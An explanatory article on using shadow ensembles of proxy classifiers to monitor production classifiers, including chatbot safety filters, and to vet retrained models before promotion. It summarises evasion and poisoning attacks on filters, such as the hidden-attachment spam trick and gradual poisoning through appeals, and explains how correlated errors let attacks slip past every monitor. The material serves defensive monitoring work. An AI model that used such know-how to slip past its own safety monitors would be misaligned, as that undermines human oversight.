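# Shadow model ensembles for checking production classifiers and promoting retrained models

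## What a shadow ensemble is and the two jobs it does

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as a spam filter, a fraud detector for card payments, or a safety filter that sorts chatbot conversations into harmful and harmless. An organisation that runs a classifier usually has one main model whose decisions take effect. A shadow ensemble is a set of other models, called proxies, that receive the same inputs as the main model but whose outputs are only logged. If a proxy flags a message as spam and the main model does not, the message still reaches the inbox, and the team has a record of the disagreement.

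Such records serve two purposes. A rise in disagreement can be a sign that the main model has begun to fail, even before the right answers are known. The team can also run a newly trained version silently on live traffic to see what it would decide before its decisions take effect.

### Scores, thresholds and the errors nobody sees

Most classifiers output a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood that the input is harmful. The team sets a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. In a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.62 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.48 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones, so one figure is not enough to describe a classifier. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a harmless input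 that it flags.

In this invented example, a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, each consisting of a user's message and the reply to it. A main model checks them for harm, and five proxies run beside it. Of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, the main model flags 900, a recall of 90%. It also flags 1,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That is only about 0.1% of them, but it makes more than half of the 1,900 daily flags false. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because the main model makes 1,100 errors a day, while a filter that never flagged anything would make 1,000.

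The team can count false alarms by having reviewers sort the 1,900 flagged exchanges, but misses are much harder to count. The 100 misses are among the 998,100 exchanges that the filter passed, so a reviewer reading those at random would find about one miss per 10,000 exchanges. If recall fell overnight from 90% to 60%, misses would rise to 400, and the only immediate sign would be 300 fewer flags, which could be mistaken for a quiet day. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calls this kind of failure silent because accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% with no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, which are seldom available in real time for safety filters. Labels are delayed in other fields too. Card fraud comes to light days or weeks later, when customers report charges they did not make, and in clinical prediction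 the outcome can take years to learn, as Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

### How a good filter goes bad

Drift is a change over time in the traffic or in its correct labels. Solozobov distinguishes three kinds, where X is the input and Y is its true class. The distribution of inputs, P(X), may change, for example when the chatbot opens in a new country and users write in a language that was rare in the filter's training data. The mix of classes, P(Y), may change, for example when harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a day after a news event. The correct label for a given input, P(Y|X), may change, for example when the operator changes its policy to forbid a request that it allowed last month.

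This last kind, concept drift, is hard to detect because the traffic can look exactly as it did before. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored it without labels. The monitoring detected the input changes every time but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Proxies have the same limitation. If all six models in the chatbot case learned the old policy, they will keep agreeing on the old answers.

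Evasion and poisoning need an adversary. In evasion, an attacker changes an input so that the deployed model misjudges it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments in a message. The spammer added an invisible first one full of reputable domain names for the filter to read. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that the next model will learn from, for example by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning in the training stage. For a team with a shadow ensemble, evasion damages the main model's decisions today, while poisoning does harm later, through a model that the team has yet to promote.

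### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends a message and the chatbot drafts a reply. The main model scores the exchange 0.31, below the 0.5 threshold, so the service delivers the reply and nothing else happens for the user.

Meanwhile, the service puts a copy of the exchange on a queue. Each of the five proxies scores the copy, sometimes after a short delay, and adds a row to the log with the exchange's identifier, the proxy's name and version, its score, and the decision based on its own threshold. Even if three of the five flag the exchange, the reply is not withdrawn. A separate program matches the log's rows by identifier and counts the exchanges on which each proxy's decision differs from the main model's. That count divided by the number of exchanges is the proxy's disagreement rate. With six models and a million exchanges a day, the log grows by six million rows a day.

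A practitioner's guide, *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), describes two places to copy the traffic. Application code can pass each input to both the old model and the new one, save both outputs and return only the old model's. Or a load balancer, the machine that distributes incoming requests, can fork the traffic. Forking duplicates everything downstream, so without precautions the system might charge a customer twice or pay twice for an outside data service. Shadowing all traffic with one model can also double the capacity needed at peak times. Five proxies as large as the main model would bring the computing load to six times the original, which is a strong reason to use small ones.

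The log should record how each model ran as well as which model it was. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) shows that identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) can give different outputs when different programs execute them. In a test of 500 prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model, processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's top choice of next token (roughly, its next word) on 1.0% of prompts. Swapping one implementation of the model's attention step for another at low precision changed it on 8.0%. Most changes occurred where two tokens were nearly tied. A safety classifier built on a language model is presumably also sensitive to these differences near its threshold, so a main model and an exact copy of it may occasionally disagree even though their weights are identical. If they disagreed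 on only 0.1% of exchanges, that would produce 1,000 disagreements a day, as many as there are harmful exchanges.

### Why a good checker makes a poor successor

To be useful for the checking job, the proxy must differ from the main model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) apply this idea in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. They divide the features (the measurable properties of an input) into two sets with no overlap and train one model on each. Only one model's output leaves the system, so an attacker who sends test inputs can learn what that model responds to, but not what the hidden one responds to. The attacker's inputs therefore get past the visible model but only partly past the hidden one, and the two models disagree more often.

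Their toy example has two features, each 0 or 1. A legitimate input is (1, 1) and a malicious one is (0, 0). If the live classifier uses both features, the attacker discovers that both must be 1 and submits (1, 1), which no model can distinguish from a legitimate input. If the live classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the attacker cannot tell that the second feature matters. A hidden model trained on the second feature then catches the attacks that leave it at 0.

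A successor has to meet a different standard: it must do the main model's own task better than the main model does. In the chatbot case, suppose a proxy catches 720 of the 900 harmful exchanges that the main model catches and 60 of the 100 that it misses, while flagging 2,000 harmless ones. This proxy would be a poor successor, because its recall is 78% against the main model's 90% and it has twice as many false positives. Now suppose there is a candidate, meaning a retrained model proposed as the next main model, with the same design as the main model and newer training data. It catches the same 900 harmful exchanges plus 50 that the main model misses, and flags only 900 harmless ones, so it has both higher recall and fewer false positives than the main model.

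Suppose attackers then find a wording that gets 300 more harmful exchanges a day past the main model, and the candidate misses the same 300 because it has the same design. The number of harmful exchanges that the candidate flags and the main model passes stays at 50. Although the proxy is the worse classifier, it is a much better alarm for this attack. It uses different features and still catches four-fifths of the 300, so its count rises from 60 to 300.

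The example makes the proxy look slightly more useful than it would be. The team cannot see which exchanges are harmful, and the two models also disagree over harmless ones, on as many as 3,000 a day if their false positives never coincide. An extra 240 disagreements must be detectable against that background. The proxy must also predict well, because one that flagged at random would disagree constantly without giving any useful warning. Sethi and Kantardzic require this of both their models. The team therefore needs a competent proxy whose errors have little correlation with the main model's.

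The team also handles disagreements differently in the two jobs. When checking the main model, it mostly watches the disagreement rate, and a high rate isn't a concern if it is steady. When testing a candidate, it wants to know which model was right in each case. If the candidate's 900 false positives are all among the main model's 1,000, the two differ on 150 exchanges a day, few enough for reviewers to read every one.

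*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow running as usually a candidate's first step towards production. The team then either promotes the candidate to main model directly or first runs a canary stage, in which the candidate's decisions take effect on a small share of live traffic. (Leong uses "canary" differently, to mean a proxy, a second classifier whose scores the team compares with the first's.) A proxy can also be promoted if it turns out to be good enough, but it is then no longer a hidden checker, so attackers can probe it and the team needs another model to watch it.

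### Other uses of the same words

Many production systems combine several models, but most of these combinations are not shadow ensembles. Gmail's spam defence, as Bursztein describes it, joins a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some undisclosed techniques, and their combined output determines what happens to the mail. This makes evasion harder because a spammer must get past all the parts at once. Sethi and Kantardzic object that it also exposes more information, because a patient attacker can probe the system to learn about any feature that influences live decisions. An attacker who has learned about all of them can imitate legitimate inputs so closely that neither detection nor retraining works. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore accept slightly easier evasion in order to notice it. The two approaches are compatible, since one aims to make a filter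 last longer and the other to show its owner sooner that it has failed. A team can run a voting ensemble as its main model with proxies beside it.

In security, "proxy model" can also mean a model that belongs to the attacker. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as a stand-in for the victim's model that gives the attacker simulated full access offline. Vassilev and colleagues call this a substitute model, and they also report that researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint after training a "shadow model" of it. A defender's proxy has a different owner and purpose. It doesn't need to imitate the main model, and a perfect imitation would never disagree with it.

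The term "shadow models" also appears in privacy research. A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri and colleagues introduced the use of shadow models for this purpose in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains models that resemble the target, using data the attacker chooses, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then trains another model to tell from a shadow model's outputs whether a record was in its training data, and applies that model to the target's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method can take thousands of shadow models, which requires a lot of compute. These shadow models don't run on the target's live traffic or check its decisions.

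### Where the practice comes from

Banks and payment companies have long called the model in use the champion and its proposed replacement the challenger. Solozobov reports that large transaction processors routinely run candidates in parallel before promotion, and that payment systems commonly observe fraud models for 120 days or more, but adds that these practices lack a theoretical grounding and known error rates. Software engineers developed a very similar practice called "dark launch", which *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* attributes to Google. It separates deploying from releasing, so a new version can run on production machines, under real load, for weeks before any customer receives its output.

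Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, applied the idea to adversarial classifiers in May 2018. He advised comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one, for instance through a dark launch that sets their outputs side by side on the same traffic. He offered this as a defence against poisoning, since an unexpectedly large change may mean that somebody has tampered with the training data. Using disagreement as an alarm on the model already in service is a separate and older idea. In a paper published two months before Bursztein's post, Sethi and Kantardzic cite work from 2008 and 2009 that detected malicious activity by tracking disagreement within an ensemble. They criticise that work for not accounting for attackers who adapt or data that arrives as a continuous stream.

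## Building proxies that fail differently from the main model

The main model in the chatbot case misses 100 harmful exchanges a day, and a proxy that misses the same 100 would not catch any of them. To build a proxy that fails differently, the team can change the random seed, the training data, the period the data covers, the features, the model architecture, or the company that supplies the base model. These changes expose different faults, and some help less than one would expect.

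### What each change can expose

The random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two models that differ only in their seed will disagree mostly on inputs near the threshold, so their disagreement measures how unstable the training is. It cannot reveal a mislabelled batch or a missing language, because both models learned from the same examples. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of language models that judge which of two answers is better. A correlation of 0 means two judges err independently, and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. Judges that differed only in their seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

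Training a proxy on a new sample of the same data adds only limited variety. A random forest trains each of its decision trees on a random sample of the data and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, trained 100 such trees on a public spam data set with 57 features. Nine features appeared in at least 80 of the trees, and 22 appeared in at least half, so a spammer who alters those few features can mislead most of the forest. A proxy trained on data from another source can expose more of the main model's mistakes. If different groups of reviewers labelled the two models' examples, a cluster of disagreements between the models may point to a mistake that one group made consistently.

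A proxy trained only on older data can expose poisoning. Suppose attackers spend the spring appealing against flags on a particular wording, and the appeals enter the training data as harmless examples. The retrained main model then allows the wording, while a proxy whose data ends in the previous autumn still flags it. Comparing each new classifier with the previous one, as Bursztein advises, also catches this if the change is large. An attacker could shift the model a little at every retraining and pass each of those comparisons, but the total shift would show up in a comparison with a fixed proxy. The method fails if the poisoning began before the proxy's data ends. The old proxy will also disagree with the main model as ordinary traffic changes, so the team has to replace it from time to time.

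Giving a proxy different features from the main model helps against evasion, as in Sethi and Kantardzic's example of a hidden model. In the chatbot service, a proxy could ignore the text and use the account's age, its sending rate and the timing of its messages. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, describe a way to divide an existing classifier's features into subsets. They shuffle each feature's values to see how much accuracy drops, add small random noise to see how sensitive the classifier is, and combine the two results into a score that guides the choice of subsets. They then train one small model on each subset. They tested this only on synthetic data, with models that vote on live decisions, so the method can produce proxies, but the results are weak evidence that those proxies would catch real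 attacks.

Changing the design can mean anything from new settings to a different kind of model. *Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) searched a space of close to a trillion settings for neural networks that detect malware and intrusions. It kept networks that performed nearly as well as the best one but had very different settings, on the theory that an attacker would target the best. The resulting ensembles did better than other defences on five data sets, though only against attackers who did not adapt.

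Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic made a larger change in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by training a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a chatbot's activations (the internal numbers the chatbot computes while processing text). On about 7,000 attempts to extract weapons-related information, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. All three had learned from similar data, which suggests that a classifier's input can matter as much as its training data.

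The last option is to start from another company's base model, which may not share the main model's gaps, for example in a rare language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited safety classifiers from different makers and found an agreement score (kappa) of 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Llama Guard was the outlier. Kappa also counts the cases in which both classifiers are right, so it doesn't measure whether they make the same mistakes.

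### Why separate origins do not guarantee separate errors

Software engineers tested the same hope long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority answer wins. The expected gain depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson reported the first rigorous test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

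Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs made more than one version fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared faults. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision.

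Knight and Leveson thought the specification had not caused the common faults, since an earlier experiment had cleared up its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that common faults are the ones most likely to survive testing. They also warned that the result came from one small program and did not show that the method never works. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

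Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

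Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, so programs with different designs can still make the same errors. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from a single bad program that the other two members of a trio could outvote, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

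A classifier's equivalent of a specification is the written policy that defines harm and the labels that reviewers assign under it. Proxies trained on the same labels will share the mistakes in those labels, even if the proxies come from six different companies. A cleverly disguised request may also be hard for every model.

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models that shared a company or an architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models,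 even after controlling for company and architecture, which makes it harder for a team to find proxies that are both competent and different.

That measure doesn't carry over directly to filters that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", because two such filters that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. For these filters, the important measure is how often they err on the same input. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies classify the logical relation between two sentences for 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors are judgement calls.

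Evidence is mixed on whether a proxy built on another company's model makes errors less correlated with the main model's. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping and found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation among leading models was almost the same between companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. This makes a small proxy from another company attractive, but the correlation is low partly because the small models are less accurate. They were right on 66% of items and the leading models on 89%, so many of the small models' errors fell on items that the leading models found easy.

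### How much five proxies are worth

Shared errors reduce the information that an ensemble provides, and a short formula estimates by how much. Score each model 1 when it errs and 0 when it is right, and call the variance of that score v. For n independent models, the average score has variance v/n. If every pair of models has the same error correlation r, the variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective size is the number of independent models whose average would have that same variance:

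effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five proxies at r = 0.5, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten proxies would count as about 1.8, and no number of them could count as more than 1/r, or 2. Other measurements show that correlations this high are realistic. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five language models correlated at about 0.52, although that figure includes correct answers as well as errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77. The same arithmetic applies to asking one model repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

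| Source | Models | Average correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

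The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a second method that doesn't need this assumption and got 2.16, compared with 2.18 from the formula. The formula may fit a shadow ensemble less well, because the team chooses members that are unlike one another and an average correlation can hide two near-duplicates. Hossain and colleagues add that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of models, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse.

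Effective size also describes the precision of an average, while a monitoring team wants to know how many of the main model's misses its proxies will flag. Suppose each proxy has 90% recall, like the main model, and the misses of any two of the six models have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that the main model and a given proxy both miss a harmful exchange is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055. Both miss 55 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, so the proxy flags 45 of the main model's 100 misses. With independent errors, it would flag 90. The weaker proxy described earlier, with 78% recall, flagged 60 because its misses had a correlation of only about 0.14 with the main model's.

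Each additional proxy catches fewer new misses. The exact numbers depend on how errors cluster, but under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes, two proxies would flag about 62 of the 100 misses, three would flag 70, four 76 and five 79. With five proxies, about 21 harmful exchanges a day would still get past all six models without causing any disagreement.

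Proxies can still be useful when voting among them gives poor results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong but some model was right. A disagreement log keeps the dissenting answers that a vote discards, though it doesn't show which side was right.

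The team should choose proxies by their measured errors. It can collect harmful exchanges with trusted labels that no model has trained on, record which ones the main model misses, and count how many of those each proxy flags. It then keeps the proxy that flags the most, adds the one that flags the most of the remaining misses, and repeats. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar precaution, testing their probe with attacks only from people whose attempts had never entered the training data.

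### Running the proxies beside the live service

Disagreement is only informative if the models received the same input. Suppose one feature is the number of messages an account sent in the past hour. If the main model receives 12 and a proxy, processing the copy forty seconds later, receives 15, they may disagree because the count changed. The service should therefore record every feature value at the time of the request, including features that only a proxy uses, and put those values on the queue with the text.

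Proxies also need read-only access. A proxy that looks up an account through the ordinary service might increase a counter that the main model reads, and so change live decisions without anyone noticing. The queue keeps the proxies from delaying the live answer, but if it fills up, the system should drop copies and count the drops. Long exchanges will be lost more often because they take longest to score and are the most likely to time out. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a harmful request in fragments through a long document. A proxy that skips long inputs would miss these attacks.

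The log includes scores because they can shift before any decision changes. If a proxy's scores for one kind of request rise from 0.05 to 0.45, its decisions stay the same at a threshold of 0.5, but the team has an early sign that something has changed. Stored scores also let the team work out, without rerunning the model, what decisions a different threshold would have produced.

The team should also keep the proxies' training data and code separate from the main model's, and no single set of credentials should be able to change both. If one job prepares the data for all six models, a single bug can damage all of them in the same way. An attacker who steals an account that can retrain both the main model and the proxies can teach them all to pass the same attack without triggering the alarm.

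Finally, the copies contain what users wrote. Sending them to another company's hosted model exposes private conversations to that company, so it is safer to use an open model from another maker and run it on the team's own machines. The team can also delete most of the text quickly, because the models disagree on few exchanges. Two models can disagree only on an exchange that at least one of them flags. If each of the five proxies flags 2,780 exchanges a day, as in the earlier example, and the main model flags 1,900, they disagree on at most 15,800 of the million. The service can keep those for a fixed period, say 30 days, along with a small random sample of the rest, which can reveal misses shared by all six models. It can delete the remaining text within a day or two and keep the scores for longer. When a user asks for their data to be deleted, the service has to delete it from the queue,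 the log and the review files as well as the main database.

### What the proxies cost

Small proxies can cut the computing load substantially. The smaller of the two stand-alone classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues compared was about a third of the size of the larger and needed about a third of the computing. One way to train a small model is distillation, in which it learns to reproduce a larger model's scores. A proxy distilled from the main model inherits its blind spots, so the team should distil from a different model.

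Probes need even less extra computation, because the chatbot has already done most of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. With all three set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, their probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly as many as the larger, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

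A probe has drawbacks as a proxy. The team needs access to the chatbot's internals, which it lacks if it rents the chatbot from another company, and it must train a new probe whenever the chatbot changes. The probe also can't easily work from the queue, because storing the activations of all 46 layers at two bytes per number would take about 190 megabytes for a 500-token exchange. It has to score the text as the chatbot processes it and send only the score to the log.

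The chatbot team might settle on these five proxies, with costs relative to the main model's.

| Proxy | Difference from the main model | Fault it can expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Another random seed | Unstable decisions near the threshold | 1 |
| B | A third of the size, with data that ends six months earlier | Poisoning since then | 0.33 |
| C | Account and timing features in place of text | Evasion by rewording | Near 0 |
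| D | A third of the size, from another company's open base model | Gaps in the main model's base model | 0.33 |
| E | Probe on the chatbot's activations | Disguised requests that the chatbot itself understands | Near 0 |

Together, the proxies add about 1.7 times the main model's computing load, compared with five times for full-size copies. Proxy A accounts for more than half of that total and will probably flag the fewest of the main model's misses. It is still useful for measuring how often two equally good models disagree when nothing is wrong. If money is short, the team can run it for a few weeks to measure that rate and then switch it off.

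## Measuring disagreement and setting the alarm

To raise an alarm from the log, the team needs a daily figure for each proxy, that figure's normal value, and a limit beyond which someone investigates.

### Turning the log into a daily figure

Suppose proxy D, which uses another company's base model, normally disagrees with the main model on 1,200 of a million daily exchanges, a rate of 0.12%. The alarm should use the rate because traffic varies. On a day with 1.3 million exchanges, the same rate produces 1,560 disagreements, which the team could mistake for an attack if it watched only the raw count.

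The team can compare the main model with all five proxies at once by averaging the five disagreement rates, counting the exchanges on which at least one proxy differs from the main model, or counting those on which most proxies do. Pooled figures can hide an attack that only one proxy catches. If 400 harmful exchanges pass the main model and only proxy E flags them, E's disagreement count rises by 400, but the average count rises by only 80 and the majority count doesn't change. It is therefore better to watch each proxy separately.

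Scores need their own measure of disagreement. Counting the exchanges where two models' scores differ by more than a fixed amount, say 0.3, works better than averaging the gap, because ordinary exchanges dilute the average. If the gap grew by 0.4 on 400 exchanges out of a million, the average would rise by only 0.00016. The models' scores need a common scale first, because 0.5 from one model may mean something different from 0.5 from another. The team can calibrate each model on labelled data, which means rescaling its scores so that about 30% of the exchanges it scores at 0.3 are harmful, and so on for other scores.

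DataDome's *How to Monitor ML Models Without Labels* describes a score-based measure from a company that detects bots. Its engineers train several models with different random seeds and measure the variance of their logits. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which magnifies differences near 0 and 1. The engineers had considered counting predictions near the threshold, because they expected a struggling classifier to become less certain. But they found that their models, which combine many decision trees, could be very confident about inputs with values they had never seen, and that the seed determined which class the models favoured. On KDD99, a public data set of network intrusions, the average variance rose as they replaced more values with ones absent from the training data. This is a vendor's own account of one experiment, and unseen values favour the method because the models have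 learned nothing about them.

### What disagreement reveals about errors

Let e(f) and e(g) be the error rates of the main model f and a proxy g, and d their disagreement rate. Two short arguments limit the disagreement rate:

- Wherever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so d ≤ e(f) + e(g).
- Wherever exactly one is wrong, they disagree, and the error rates cannot differ by more than the share of such inputs, so d ≥ |e(f) − e(g)|.

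With only two classes, d is exactly e(f) + e(g) − 2b, where b is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong.

In the chatbot case, the main model makes 1,100 errors a day. Suppose D makes 1,500, of which 100 are misses and 1,400 are false positives. The two models must disagree on between 400 and 2,600 exchanges a day. At the normal 1,200 disagreements, the formula gives b = 700, so on 700 exchanges a day both models are wrong and are logged as agreeing. If their misses correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier example, 55 of these are shared misses, and the other 645 are harmless exchanges that both models flag.

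Disagreement can therefore be low even when both models are wrong together. If a campaign adds 400 harmful exchanges that both models miss, e(f), e(g) and b all rise by the same amount, and d doesn't change. The disagreement rate can't fall below the gap between the two error rates, so it reveals a failure that affects one model much more than the other.

### When disagreement estimates the error rate

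Under some conditions, disagreement estimates the error rate itself. Two networks with the same design and the same error rate ε could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2ε of inputs, but Nakkiran and Bansal found that the disagreement nearly equalled ε when each network had its own training data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that this still nearly holds when the networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random seeds. For image classifiers trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, the error rate was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7% when only the starting weights differed. When the training data differed too, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%.

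If many copies of a filter are calibrated as a group, the rate at which two of them disagree equals the expected error rate of one. Calibrated here means that among the exchanges that a share q of the copies flag, a share q is actually harmful. Two copies picked at random disagree on such an exchange with probability 2q(1 − q), since one must flag it and the other pass it. A single copy wrongly flags a harmless exchange with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly passes a harmful one with probability (1 − q)q, so its total probability of error is also 2q(1 − q). Because the two probabilities match for every value of q, the two rates match over all the traffic. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error can be no larger than a measure of the miscalibration.

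The copies may not remain calibrated after the traffic changes. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large general image collection, disagreement approximated error except in three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. They acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, which defeats the purpose of estimating error without them.

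Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* and call the method circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate the group of copies predicts for itself, so it matches the true error rate only when the group's confidence is well calibrated. They also found that calibration got worse as the copies disagreed more, even on data like the training data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a monitoring team most needs it.

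Proxy A, the copy of the main model with another seed, is the only one of the five that fits this theory. If the equality held exactly, A and the main model would disagree on about 1,100 exchanges a day. If attackers find a wording that every copy passes, then q = 0 for those exchanges, and the predicted error is zero while the actual error is 100%. Even a correct estimate of the error would be a poor measure of missed harm, because 1,000 of the main model's 1,100 errors are false positives.

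### Models trained to disagree

A more cautious approach asks how bad the error could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(f, h) as the disagreement between two models on new inputs minus their disagreement on old ones. If h always gives the correct label, disagreement with h is the same thing as error, so by definition

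error on new inputs = error on old inputs + Δ(f, truth)

The team can measure the error on old inputs, for which it has labels, but not the second term. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a simple model that agrees with f on the old inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the truth has no larger discrepancy than the critic, then

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + Δ(f, critic) + sampling margin

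The intuition behind the bound is that if a critic trained to disagree with f on new inputs while matching it on old ones can't disagree much, the true labels probably don't either. On 11 collections of image benchmarks, excluding classifiers trained to make old and new inputs look alike, the version of the bound that used the classifier's own output scores held for 98.9% of the shifts tested. For the excluded classifiers, it held 75% of the time. Four methods that estimate the error instead of bounding it were off by 7 to 11 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the bound, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases.

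The bound suits the chatbot filter poorly. The sampling margin is √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)), where n and m are the numbers of old and new inputs and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million of each and δ = 1%, the margin is 0.34%, or about 3,400 exchanges a day, three times the main model's total errors. A sharper inequality for rare events might shrink it. A more serious problem is that people who evade a filter choose inputs to defeat it. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by noting that nature doesn't choose new inputs and labels to defeat a particular classifier, so their argument gives no support here.

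The critic is also hard to train. Disagreement is a count, which gradient-based training can't optimize directly, so researchers substitute a smooth loss function. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. A critic that disagrees less than it could makes the bound too optimistic. Their replacement loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, which suggests that some earlier bounds were too low.

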